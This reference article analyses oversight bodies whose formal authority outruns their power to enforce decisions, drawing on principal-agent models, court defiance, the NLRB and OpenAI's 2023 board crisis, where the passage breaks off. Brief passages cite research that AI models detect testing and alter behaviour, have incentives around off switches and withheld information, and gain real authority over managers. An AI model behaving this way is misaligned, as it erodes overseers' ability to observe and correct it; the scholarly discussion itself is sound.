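# Oversight bodies with formal authority but no enforcement capacity

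## The right to decide and the ability to have a decision carried out

An oversight body, such as a court, company board, inspectorate or regulator, supervises the conduct of a person, firm, state or machine. It usually has some right, granted by statute, charter, treaty or contract, to decide what the supervised party may do. Having that right does not ensure that its decisions are carried out. It often depends on the supervised party itself, or on a third party with other priorities, to act on them.

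Presidents Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower of the United States both found that their orders were not always carried out, although nobody in these accounts disputed their right to give them. *How powerful is the presidency?* (Neustadt, 2012), an extract posted online from a much older book, describes Truman's repeated experience of office in the words "Do this, do that, and nothing will happen." Eisenhower, the next president, took this less calmly. An aide told Richard Neustadt in 1958 that Eisenhower still expected a decision to be "the end of it" and reacted with "shocked surprise" when it came back undone. Neustadt had worked for Truman before becoming a professor, as *Standing Neustadt on His Head* (Greenstein, 2010) recounts.

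In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to decide a matter, from real authority, which is effective control over what happens, whoever holds the right. Their example is the large company, where shareholders have limited control over the board they elect, top executives may dominate that board, and the executives often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

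An advisory body has no right to decide, and the recipient breaks no rule by ignoring its advice. Many bodies with "oversight" in their name only advise. The Policing Project's *What Does Police Oversight Look Like?* examined the ordinances of the 100 largest US cities and found police oversight bodies in 64% of them. More than half of those bodies could only review particular incidents after the event. Only 26 cities had a body that reviewed police policy in advance. The body could set policy in six of those cities (Los Angeles, San Francisco, Detroit, Milwaukee, Kansas City and Oakland) and could only make recommendations in the other 20.

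Even among the six, commissions with the same formal authority did not achieve the same results. San Francisco and Kansas City both have commissions that can set policy, but San Francisco's is far more active, which the Policing Project attributes partly to its much larger staff and budget. A body can also have some influence without such authority. Some police inspectors general, who can investigate and recommend but cannot give orders, have published reports that led to significant changes of policy.

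The management scholar Henry Mintzberg divides a decision into five stages: information, advice, choice, authorization and execution. An advisory board takes part only in the first two. A body with formal authority also chooses and authorizes, but its authority is real only if execution follows. Rantakari (2018) observes in *Simon Says?* that economists have studied the stages from information to choice at length, but have given much less attention to the last step, from authorization to execution.

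### The orders a subordinate will accept

Herbert Simon defined authority to include having a decision carried out. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, Simon (1951) compared an employment contract with a contract of sale and asked what limits the parties would rationally place on an employer's authority. A seller promises a particular thing, while a worker agrees to let the boss choose, day by day, which actions the worker performs. But the worker accepts the boss's choice only if it falls within a certain set of actions, which Simon called the "area of acceptance". Orders within this area determine what the worker does, but orders outside it do not, even if the contract is on the boss's side.

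An older form of this idea comes from Chester Barnard, who wrote about management from his experience running the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. *Chester Barnard revisited* (Walsh and Brady, 2019) shows that Barnard held in 1938 that the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. He thought it surprising how generally people disobey orders, even in the best organisations. Organisations still work because most orders fall in what Barnard called a "zone of indifference", where nobody thinks of questioning them. Barnard also saw that an employee can reject all of an employer's authority by quitting, while a soldier or the citizen of a coercive state cannot.

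Punishment can widen the area of acceptance, but it explains less obedience than one might expect. Rantakari quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that employees follow instructions and citizens obey laws far more than the available sanctions can account for. Arrow thought each person obeys because they expect the others to. If he was right, obedience can look solid for years and then collapse suddenly, much as it did for OpenAI's board in November 2023. An overseer also cannot solve the problem, which courts face too, by ordering someone else to enforce the first order, because that person has their own area of acceptance.

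Authority is hard to measure by compliance, because sensible superiors avoid orders that their subordinates would refuse. Simon, in a 1947 book quoted by Rantakari, wrote that the superior's restraint matters as much as the subordinate's obedience. An oversight body with a perfect record of compliance may therefore have great power, or it may have asked only for what those it oversees were ready to give. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their agents, but note that the count would have to correct for proposals that agents don't make because they know they will fail.

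### Aghion and Tirole's model

Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority comes from information. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, hires an agent, such as the management, to find a project and carry it out. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike at first. The principal's favourite would earn a profit B, while the agent's would bring the agent a private benefit b, such as perks, an easier life or a better career. Some projects would seriously harm one party or the other, so neither will pick one blindly.

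Both players then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Each chooses how much effort to put in, and the effort required rises steeply as the probability of success approaches 1. The congruence parameter α (alpha), which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the two parties' interests agree. If the agent's favourite project goes ahead, the principal can expect αB from it. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both favour the same project.

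Suppose the contract gives the principal formal authority. With probability E the principal knows the payoffs, picks the best project and earns B, whatever the agent recommends. With probability (1 − E)e the principal knows nothing and the agent knows everything. The principal then accepts the agent's proposal, because an expected αB is better than doing nothing, and the agent has real authority without any formal authority. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead and the principal earns zero. Adding up these cases and subtracting the cost of the principal's own effort, g(E), gives the principal's expected payoff:

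EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Suppose E = 0.2, e = 0.8 and α = 0.6. The principal has an unrestricted right to decide, but makes an informed choice, and so exercises real control, in only 20% of cases. These contribute 0.2B. The agent's proposal decides the outcome in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases, which contribute 0.64 × 0.6B = 0.384B. The principal therefore earns 0.584B before the cost of effort.

If the principal has so many other matters to handle that E falls to 0.05, and the agent works as hard as before, the gross payoff is 0.05B + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6B = 0.506B, and the agent's proposal settles 76% of cases. The contract is unchanged, but control has moved to the agent because the principal no longer has time to investigate.

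In the full model, an agent who expects less interference from the principal has more reason to investigate, so e rises as E falls, and the principal can end up better or worse off. If, for instance, the agent's effort followed the rule e = 1 − E, the overloaded principal would face an agent with e = 0.95 and would earn about 0.592B, slightly more than at the start. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its managers have somewhat more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because overload makes a promise not to interfere believable.

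That result is little comfort to inspectors and regulators, because it depends on the agent's initiative being valuable. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with what economists call monitoring, where everybody knows in advance which actions are wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company funds. In those cases, more checking makes the agent behave better. Most of what an inspectorate does is closer to catching tax cheats than to choosing investments, so overload is mainly a loss.

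Another result applies more easily to oversight bodies. Aghion and Tirole let the agent decide whether to hand over information that would make the principal's investigation easier. The agent gains from doing so only if the principal's preferred project would give it, on average, a larger share of b than it can expect from getting its own way. With e = 0.8, that share would have to exceed 80%. When interests diverge, an overseer's right to overrule therefore gives those it oversees a reason to withhold information.

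Writers on AI have used both parts of this argument. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the model to a machine that acts strategically, and pointed out that such a machine has incentives concerning both an off switch and the information a human needs to use it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the related argument that an AI system that advises managers by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while the managers keep formal sign-off.

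The model has one large limitation for the study of oversight, though. It assumes that the principal "may always overrule the agent" and that the overruling always works. The model therefore covers a principal that fails through ignorance, but not one that knows the right answer and gives an order that isn't carried out, which was Truman's complaint.

### Adding the chance of disobedience

A small change to the model brings that complaint in. The extension that follows is this reference's own and does not appear in Aghion and Tirole. Let q be the chance that the agent obeys an order from an informed principal. If the agent disobeys, it does what it would have done anyway, which is worth eαB to the principal on average. An informed principal can therefore expect qB + (1 − q)eαB, and an uninformed one eαB as before. Holding e fixed, and weighting the two cases by E and 1 − E, the gross payoff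 comes to:

eαB + Eq(1 − eα)B

The leading term is what the principal gets by leaving the agent alone. Everything that oversight adds is in the other term. With e = 0.8 and α = 0.6 as before, the figures are:

| Chance that the principal knows (E) | Chance that the agent obeys (q) | Gross payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.584B |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.506B |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.532B |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.506B |
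| 0.2 | 0 | 0.480B |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.480B |

When the agent never obeys (q = 0), better information does not help the principal, who earns 0.48B whether E is 0.05, 0.2 or 1. The principal's payoff depends on knowledge and obedience only through their product, E × q. A principal who knows the answer a fifth of the time (E = 0.2) and gets its way on a quarter of those occasions (q = 0.25) therefore earns the same as the overloaded principal (E = 0.05) with a perfectly obedient agent (q = 1).

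The gain from a little more information is proportional to q, and investigating takes resources, so a principal whom nobody obeys has good reason to stop investigating. An inspectorate that seldom inspects may therefore seem short of inspectors when the underlying problem is that its findings have no effect, in which case adding inspectors would change little.

The extension is crude because it gives every order the same chance of being obeyed, whereas Simon's area of acceptance implies that agents comply with easy orders but resist unwelcome ones. It also leaves out the extra effort an agent makes when it expects to get its own way, and it does not explain what determines q.

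*Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006) models this more fully, with a principal who can neither do the job in person nor overrule whoever does it. In the paper's example, a university dean can set standards for teaching, but tenured professors can sabotage the standards by applying them halfheartedly, and the dean can neither easily dismiss the professors nor teach all the classes. In the abstract of the published version, Zabojnik (2010) amends Aghion and Tirole by stating that the principal has to be informed to give an order and the worker has to be willing to follow it.

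In this model, the principal enforces decisions mainly through the threat of dismissal. The strength of that threat depends equally on what the worker would lose by having to find another job and what the principal would pay to find and train a replacement. Suppose a disobedient worker brings in nothing, a well-matched replacement would bring in 100, and half of all replacements are well matched, so that a new hire is worth 50 on average. If recruiting and training cost more than 50, dismissal hurts the principal more than tolerating the disobedience, and a worker who knows this need not fear it. Marino and colleagues checked the model's general prediction against surveys of American organisations from 1996–97 and 2002. They found that workers had more autonomy where they would be costly to replace and where they had good prospects elsewhere. Firms may also give such workers autonomy for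 other reasons, but this correlation is what one would expect if managers delegate partly because they have no choice.

### Five capacities

Five capacities describe what an overseer can do: access, execution, sanction, speed and staying power. They give a more usable description than E and q, which are too coarse for comparing a court with a nuclear inspectorate.

Access is the ability to find out what the overseen is doing without needing its permission. It is the main determinant of E, and it cannot depend on permission because the overseen has the incentive to keep quiet described above. The Policing Project reports that the Los Angeles police commission and its inspector general can go directly into police files without waiting for the department to send them. Bodies that cannot do this need some way to enforce their requests, usually a subpoena, so their access depends on their ability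 to make somebody comply. Even open files are not always enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, a difficulty that remains even for an overseer with the model's full internal parameters and training logs.

Execution is the ability to carry out a decision oneself or to have it carried out by someone who will obey. Very few oversight bodies have much of this ability themselves. Most rely on borrowed enforcement, in which another body, such as the police, a court or a payment system operator, carries out their decisions for as long as it is willing to.

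A sanction is a penalty that the overseer can impose on those who disobey. It differs from execution because the overseen party still has to act, and the overseer can only penalize refusal. Oakland's police commission has a say in selecting or removing the chief of police, which gives a chief some reason to listen to it on other matters. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls of medical devices and withdraw permission to sell them, and Rost rates its accountability arrangements for AI devices as strong partly for that reason. As the dismissal example showed, a sanction is a weak threat if imposing it would harm the overseer more than the disobedience does.

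Speed is the ability to act before the harm occurs. Aghion and Tirole found that the more urgent a decision is, the less thoroughly the principal investigates and the more likely it is to rubber-stamp the proposal. Company directors who first see the annual report when it arrives for approval can usually do little except approve it. Delay also makes it harder to say no. In a case Aghion and Tirole consider, an agent may start a project without prior approval, and the principal can stop it later, but only at a loss. The principal will then let a mildly bad project run and intervene only when continuing would lose more than stopping. An overseer that acts late may therefore keep its full right of veto but find it worth using only in the worst cases.

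Staying power is a body's protection against being removed, underfunded or bypassed because of a decision it made. While the other capacities describe what a body can do today, staying power determines whether it can do the same again after an unwelcome decision. Budgets are the easiest part of this to observe. The Policing Project found only six front-end police bodies, other than inspectors general, with considerable funding and staff. It surveyed each city only once, so the results don't show whether a poorly funded body had always been poor or a city council had cut its budget as punishment.

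The capacities also explain why it matters whether a supervisor can block an action or only flag it. Flagging means reporting the action to someone, while blocking means stopping it from taking effect. Flagging requires only access from the supervisor, but what happens next depends on whether the recipient reads the flag, agrees with it, has the means to act and still has time. In the extended model, a flag raises E and leaves q unchanged. Blocking requires execution and enough speed to use it.

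### Conditions for effective human oversight

Researchers have also proposed conditions for effective human oversight of AI systems, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, which requires such oversight for high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access to the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. On their account, a person who has the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

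Causal power corresponds closely to the ability to have a decision carried out. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who can only watch a risk materialise lacks it. So does a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the person's actions by default. They say a factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that rates university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the rating and report the problem to the supplier.

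Epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues describe it, requires more than access as defined above. The overseer must also understand what state the system is in, which interventions exist and what each would do. An inspector may be free to enter any building and still not understand what is there. This is a gap in the five capacities, which assume a competent overseer. Self-control and fitting intentions likewise concern the person more than the office. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day, with almost nothing happening, may be unable to keep paying attention, whatever powers the job carries. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats this as a matter of job design and recommends giving overseers stimulating work and autonomy, but concedes that good design may not stop a person whose interests conflict with the task.

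None of the four conditions covers sanctions or protection from reprisal. That is understandable when the overseer is monitoring software and works for an employer that wants the oversight to succeed. But a fine can influence the company that sells a robot, even though it can't correct a malfunctioning robot, so the conditions fit less well when the overseer is monitoring a company or government with a stake in the decision.

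Some experimental evidence suggests that overseers who feel they have less causal power also feel they know less. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice about what to do felt less causally connected to the crash, and less knowledgeable about the situation, than those who had a choice. The study measured feelings, so it does not show that powerless overseers actually learn less. But the results fit the extended model's prediction that people have little reason to inform themselves about what they cannot change.

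*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds its framework around monitoring and intervening, and warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but without the agency to do it. It lists flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions, alongside correcting an output and halting a process. That grouping is reasonable for designing a workflow, since a flag may well be the right response to a borderline case. But it is too broad for judging whether an overseer can get its decisions carried out, because an overseer who can only flag still needs someone else to intervene. The paper partly allows for this by spreading oversight over several layers, so that a front-line operator corrects single outputs while developers retrain the system and compliance officers enforce the rules. This raises the question of which layers must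 obey which.

Rost borrows three conditions of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: the conduct must be observable, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost adds corrigibility, which covers mechanisms to correct or shut down a system, including the institutional authority to compel changes. Observability corresponds to access, consequences to sanction, and corrigibility to much of execution. None of the five capacities corresponds to the demand for a justification. The police inspectors general suggest that such a demand may have some effect even when no penalty follows, since their reports led to changes they had no power to order.

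## Courts and the US labour board: decisions that others must carry out

Courts have about as much formal authority as an overseer can have, but very little ability to carry out their own decisions. Alexander Hamilton explained why in May 1788 in *Federalist 78*, one of a series of essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive's help even to give effect to that judgment.

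Hamilton thought this weakness made courts safe. Critics of the Constitution feared judges who would hold office for life and could set aside laws. Hamilton replied that a court without soldiers or money could not threaten the people's liberty unless it combined with another branch. He thought it more likely that the other branches would intimidate the judges, and he defended life tenure as their main protection. In terms of the five capacities, Hamilton's courts had staying power but lacked execution.

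This argument deals with judges who abuse their power. It is less reassuring to someone who has won a case against a government that doesn't want to comply, because a court that lacks the power to oppress people also needs help to protect them.

### Georgia in 1832 and Little Rock in 1957

In 1831 Georgia imprisoned two missionaries, Samuel Worcester and Elizur Butler, for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. The Supreme Court ruled for them the next year. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokee were a separate nation with a right to live free of Georgia's interference. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* reports that Cherokee leaders hoped the decision would persuade the federal government to step in. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives, the Court also ordered the missionaries' release, but Georgia ignored the order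 and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it.

The Court had addressed its mandate to a Georgia court, so Jackson disobeyed no order by staying out. The justices adjourned until the following January before they could consider Georgia's refusal. A dispute with South Carolina eventually led to the missionaries' release. That state was threatening to nullify federal tariffs, and Jackson's allies did not want a confrontation with Georgia at the same time. According to Teaching American History, Martin Van Buren, the incoming vice president, arranged a compromise in which Georgia repealed the law and the missionaries accepted a pardon. They left prison in January 1833, about ten months after winning their case. Nobody enforced the wider ruling about Cherokee land, and in 1838 the US Army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to move west.

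In Little Rock, Arkansas, the Court did get help from the president. It had ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional, and nine Black students were due to enter the city's Central High School in September 1957. Governor Orval Faubus stationed the Arkansas National Guard, the state's part-time military force, outside the school to turn them away. When a federal judge ordered him to stop, Faubus withdrew the Guard, but a hostile crowd took its place. On 24 September President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers and took the Arkansas Guard under federal command, and the students went in the next day under military escort. The Guard now had orders to protect the students, and some of its soldiers stayed until the end of the school year.

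The school board then asked to suspend desegregation for two and a half years because of the turmoil. In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) the Supreme Court refused. It held that its reading of the Constitution binds state governors and legislators, and that officials could not postpone the students' rights because of disorder the state had helped to cause. All nine justices signed the opinion individually, which was very unusual. Faubus responded by closing the city's public high schools for a year. The soldiers who had got nine students into one school the year before could not make the state keep it open. The schools reopened in August 1959, after a federal court had struck down the closure law and voters had removed three segregationists from the school board.

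### Contempt of court

The main enforcement tool that courts have of their own is contempt, a finding that someone has disobeyed an order, which usually carries a penalty. In the US federal courts, the order must first be clear enough for the person to know what it requires. If the winning side believes that the other has disobeyed, it asks the judge to demand an explanation, and the judge holds a hearing. A judge who finds clear and convincing evidence of a violation can hold the person in civil contempt. The penalty may be a fine that grows every day, or jail, and it ends when the person complies. The judge can also award compensation to the winning side.

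Criminal contempt punishes a wilful violation that has already happened, so complying later doesn't cancel it. It requires a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, if the penalty is serious, a jury. The judge normally asks the government's lawyers to prosecute and must appoint another lawyer if they decline. The president can pardon a person convicted of criminal contempt, but most lawyers think a pardon cannot lift a civil penalty meant to secure compliance.

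If the judge orders someone to jail, US marshals make the arrest. A statute requires them to carry out federal court orders, but they belong to the Justice Department and their director answers to the attorney general. NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) points out that the president could therefore tell them not to act against administration officials. A procedural rule lets judges appoint other people to serve some orders, and some lawyers believe judges could use it to appoint a substitute for the marshals. Courts have hardly tested the idea, and a substitute would still have to get past an official's guards.

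Fines raise the same difficulty. When a private company won't pay a fine, marshals can seize its property or a court can order its bank to hand over the money. The Justice Department collects criminal fines and most other debts owed to the United States. If the offender is a federal agency, the department would have to collect from its own client. Lawyers also disagree about whether a court can fine the government.

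*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, examines how federal judges had used contempt against federal agencies. Judges were sometimes willing to find an agency in contempt, but higher courts almost always blocked any substantial penalty. Parrillo concluded that a contempt finding still mattered because officials and government lawyers regarded it as a disgrace.

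A court's threat against a named official can also bring compliance without an arrest. Early in 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to appear in person over a detainee whose case the agency had mishandled. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that ICE released the detainee, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. In another Minnesota case that February, Judge Laura Provinzino held a government lawyer personally in civil contempt, according to Executive Functions.

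### The National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which protects the right of most private-sector workers in the United States to organise, has less power to enforce its decisions than a court. A worker, union or employer files a charge with a regional office, which investigates it. If the charge has merit and the parties don't settle, the agency's general counsel brings a complaint before an administrative law judge. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the agency's five-seat Board. The Board can order an employer to take back a dismissed worker with back pay, or to bargain with a union. It cannot fine an employer for breaking the law, and an employer that ignores its order faces no immediate penalty.

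To make an order enforceable, the Board has to petition a federal court of appeals under section 10(e) of the National Labor Relations Act. The court reviews the Board's legal reasoning and accepts its findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. If the court agrees with the Board, it issues its own judgment, and an employer that still refuses to comply risks being held in contempt. The Board therefore relies on a court for enforcement, and the court in turn relies on the marshals. In urgent cases, the Board can ask a district court for a temporary injunction before reaching a decision, but a judge must agree to that too.

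Employers can use this sequence to gain time. An employer that disputes a union's election victory usually cannot appeal against the result directly, so it refuses to bargain, waits for the Board to find the refusal unlawful, and then challenges that finding in a court of appeals. The NLRB's summary of decisions for one week in July (NLRB, 2026) lists such a ruling against a surgery centre in California. It also includes a case in which the Board took more than five years to review an administrative law judge's decision from May 2021. The Board dismissed some of the union's allegations in that case because the union had missed a six-month filing deadline.

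A dismissed worker may wait years without the job or its income. Back pay eventually covers lost wages, minus what the worker earned elsewhere, so an employer owes little to a worker who quickly finds another job. By the time the case ends, the worker may not want to return, and support for the union may have faded. Delay also costs employers, whose liability for back pay and interest keeps growing. In Bloomberg Government's *Labor Board Regions Struggle With Understaffing as Cases Pile Up*, Steven Suflas, a lawyer who represents companies, said that clients want certainty and that some cases had been open for months without any contact from the agency. NLRB employees interviewed for the article said that evidence was going stale.

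In January 2025 the Board lost even the ability to issue orders when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, one of its three remaining members. The Board needs three members to decide a case, and no president had fired one before. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Board Plucks ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Since Quorum Restored* reports that Trump took six months to nominate people for the seats already vacant, and the Senate took another five to confirm two of the nominees. Other officials kept parts of the agency running under delegated powers, but by October about 500 cases were waiting for a Board ruling. During that time an employer that had lost before an administrative law judge could appeal to a Board that was unable to rule, which left no Board order for a court of appeals to enforce.

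The two new members took office on 7 January 2026, restoring the Board's quorum. The next day the Board issued its first rulings, all in cases where nobody had challenged the judge's decision (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Labor Board Gets Back in Action With Routine Decisions*, 2026). In March the agency still had about 17,000 open investigations, almost 10,000 of them more than six months old, according to its operations chief (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says*, 2026). It normally processes about 20,000 a year. Jennifer Abruzzo, general counsel under President Biden, predicted that the loss of judges and senior staff would slow the Board with or without a quorum (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Staff Exodus Hinders Board From Digging Out of Backlog*).

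On 30 October 2026 the NLRB announced favourable figures for the year. Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026) found that dismissals had risen by 49%, which the announcement did not mention. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from dismissing more charges, though the percentage alone does not show whether those dismissals were justified.

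The Board also remains easy to stop. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court ended independent agency members' protection against removal in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and warns that a single dismissal could again leave the Board unable to act. That warning seems slightly overstated. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026), the Senate's confirmations in August gave the Board a 3–1 Republican majority, so a president would have to dismiss two of its four members to stop it.

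### Counting violations of court orders

Federal judges still have the life tenure that Hamilton defended, but since January 2025 many have found that the federal government disobeyed their orders. Several organisations have tried to count these cases but have counted different things.

An early Washington Post count of the Trump administration's noncompliance with court orders, summarised by NationofChange, included misrepresenting facts and using procedural workarounds as well as outright refusal. Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reported a narrower Associated Press review, limited to lawsuits over policy and similar matters in which a district judge had ruled that the administration was violating an order. According to *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders*, the reporters started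 from watchdog groups' lists, added cases from news coverage and checked these against court records. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation*, which reached its fourth edition in March 2026, includes cases where judges voiced concern about noncompliance without making a formal finding.

The largest count covers habeas corpus cases, in which immigrants ask a judge to rule that their detention is unlawful. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) gives the latest total from a tracker run by the legal publication Lawfare. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* explains that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote programs to search court dockets for likely cases, and a person then checked that a judge had found a violation in each one. The tracker includes some trivial violations, such as a missed filing, as well as late releases and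 transfers of detainees out of a district despite an order to keep them there. It excludes conduct that angered judges but did not breach a specific order.

| Count | Latest date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, in NationofChange | July 2025 | Defiance, misrepresentation or evasion after adverse rulings | 57 of 165 |
| Associated Press, in Thanawala | About April 2026 | Policy and similar lawsuits with a finding of violation | 31, about 1 in 8 of those where courts blocked the administration |
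| Just Security | March 2026 | Cases other than immigration habeas with judicial concern about noncompliance | 34 |
| Just Security | June 2026 | Immigration habeas cases with noncompliance | At least 740 |
| Pompilio | December 2026 | Immigration habeas cases with a violated order | 1,444 |

To judge how common disobedience is, we need to compare the totals in the table with the number of cases in which it could have happened. Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo (2026), in *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants*, counted 100,793 habeas cases between January 2025 and 1 December 2026, so Pompilio's total is about 1.4% of that number. Many of those cases will not have produced an order the government could violate, so the rate among cases with orders is higher. Each case can also contain several violations. A list Judge Schiltz compiled in Minnesota covered at least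 96 orders in 74 cases.

Some violations of court orders are never counted. Lawfare notes that the courts' filing system has no code for them, and that in New Jersey some came to light only because a judge made the government search its own files. The government admitted to more than 50 violations.

The administration denies that it is defying the law. White House spokeswoman Abigail Jackson told the Associated Press that higher courts had overturned "unlawful district court rulings" and that the administration would keep complying with lawful ones. Higher courts sided with the administration, at least in part, in 15 of the 31 lawsuits. A Justice Department spokesperson quoted by The Daily Beast blamed "rogue judges" for the overwhelming habeas caseload. The same article quotes Harvard law professor Noah Feldman, who said the courts were still trying to work out whether they faced systematic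 disobedience or a mixture of overload, incompetence and disrespect.

In general, a party must obey a court order until a court suspends or reverses it, even if the order turns out to be wrong, so winning on appeal is a weak defence for disobeying it. But officials who expect to win on appeal have less reason to fear sanctions for disobeying. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this complaint in a June 2025 dissent, writing that the Supreme Court was rewarding noncompliance. Still, the administration eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits.

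### Who enforces the enforcers?

The Board needs a court to enforce its orders, the court needs the marshals, and the marshals answer to an attorney general whom the president can dismiss. Each of these people has what Simon calls an area of acceptance, a limited range of orders they will follow, and so would anyone appointed to punish disobedient marshals. If people obey only because an enforcer stands behind the order, each enforcer needs another enforcer without end, a problem known as the enforcement regress.

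The economist Kaushik Basu, in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), answers that the chain can close into a circle. The argument has six steps:

1. A law or court order is ink on paper. Writing it does not change what anyone is able to do, or what would happen if everyone acted in a given way.
2. Police officers, judges and presidents are in the same position as everybody else, since they too choose whether to do what the order requires.
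3. People choose what seems best to them, given what they expect others to do.
4. An order can therefore change behaviour only by changing what people expect of one another.
5. More than one set of expectations can sustain itself. A marshal who expects colleagues and superiors to support the court has good reason to make the arrest, since refusing could end a career. A marshal who expects them to side with the official has good reason to stay at home.
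6. A public order can move people to the obedient pattern, because all of them know that the others have heard it too.

On this account, a final enforcer is not necessary. The marshal obeys because of what the director may do, and the director obeys because of what Congress, the courts and the public may do. All of them obey partly because they expect the marshals to obey.

*What Is Law?* (2012), by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, shows how an institution's decisions could be enforced without police. In its model, a seller can cheat two buyers. Only a boycott by both buyers would deter the seller, but they may disagree about what counts as cheating. A public institution that classifies conduct as right or wrong lets them act together. Its classifications have to be clear, stable and general enough for each buyer to predict what the other will do, and close enough to both buyers' own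 views that they want to support the institution.

The same reasoning applies to a governor who ignores a court. Suppose the governor gains 10 from doing so and loses 6 for each of two groups, such as state employees and business owners, that withdraws its support. Against one group the governor is still 4 ahead and carries on. Against both, the governor would lose 2 and so complies. Withdrawing support costs a group 2, and each group gains 5 if the governor complies. A group that acts alone ends up with −2, and if both act, each gets 3. If p is the chance that the other group acts, then acting is worth

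3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

which is positive only when p is above 0.4. Two groups that both detest the governor's defiance will still do nothing if each puts the chance of the other acting at 30%. A clear ruling helps if it raises that figure above 40%, and so can any public sign of what others intend, such as the letter that most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. The psychologist Tom Tyler found in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that whether people saw legal authorities as legitimate affected their compliance more than fear of punishment did. Someone who obeys out of duty doesn't need to predict what others will do. The account is also hard to test, since almost any result can look like proof that people had the matching expectations, so it is most useful where there is separate evidence of what they expected.

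### How well the coordination account fits

Georgia's officials had good reason to expect no federal action in 1832, because Jackson openly supported moving the Cherokee west. The Court's ruling was public and clear, but it did not change what anyone expected the president to do. The missionaries went free without a new ruling, after South Carolina's threat had changed what federal and state politicians wanted from each other.

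The coordination account explains the soldiers' behaviour at Little Rock better than the crowd's. The Arkansas Guard obeyed Faubus and then Eisenhower within a month, although its members' views on segregation can hardly have changed in that time. Their commander had changed, and each soldier could expect the others to follow the new chain of command. Neustadt, who used Little Rock as an example of a presidential order that was carried out, stressed that the order was unambiguous and widely publicised, that the troops had the means to execute it, and that they accepted the president's right to give it. The coordination account would predict the first two conditions, clarity and publicity. But while shared expectations held the army together, the crowd outside the school did not come to share an expectation of obedience. Its members still wanted to disobey, and the army used armed paratroopers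 against them.

The NLRB's lost year fits less well. The Board lacked the third member it needed for a quorum, so it could not issue any orders, whatever employers expected.

The recent court cases test this more directly, since officials have seldom announced that they would disobey. Thanawala reports that government lawyers have instead argued over the meaning of words, cited favourable appeals rulings and claimed that their actions fell outside an order's scope. A dispute about wording leaves officials, judges and voters unsure whether others see a violation, which an open refusal would make obvious to all of them. People who would object to defiance therefore find it harder to know when others will object with them. Lawyers also argue this way when they honestly believe that they are complying, so the tactic alone does not prove an intention to defy the courts.

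## OpenAI's board in November 2023: authority over a company whose staff would not follow

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the right to do so, but nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. They were much more open about their defiance than officials who disobey American courts, who seldom say so. The board gave way within five days of dismissing him.

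### The board's powers

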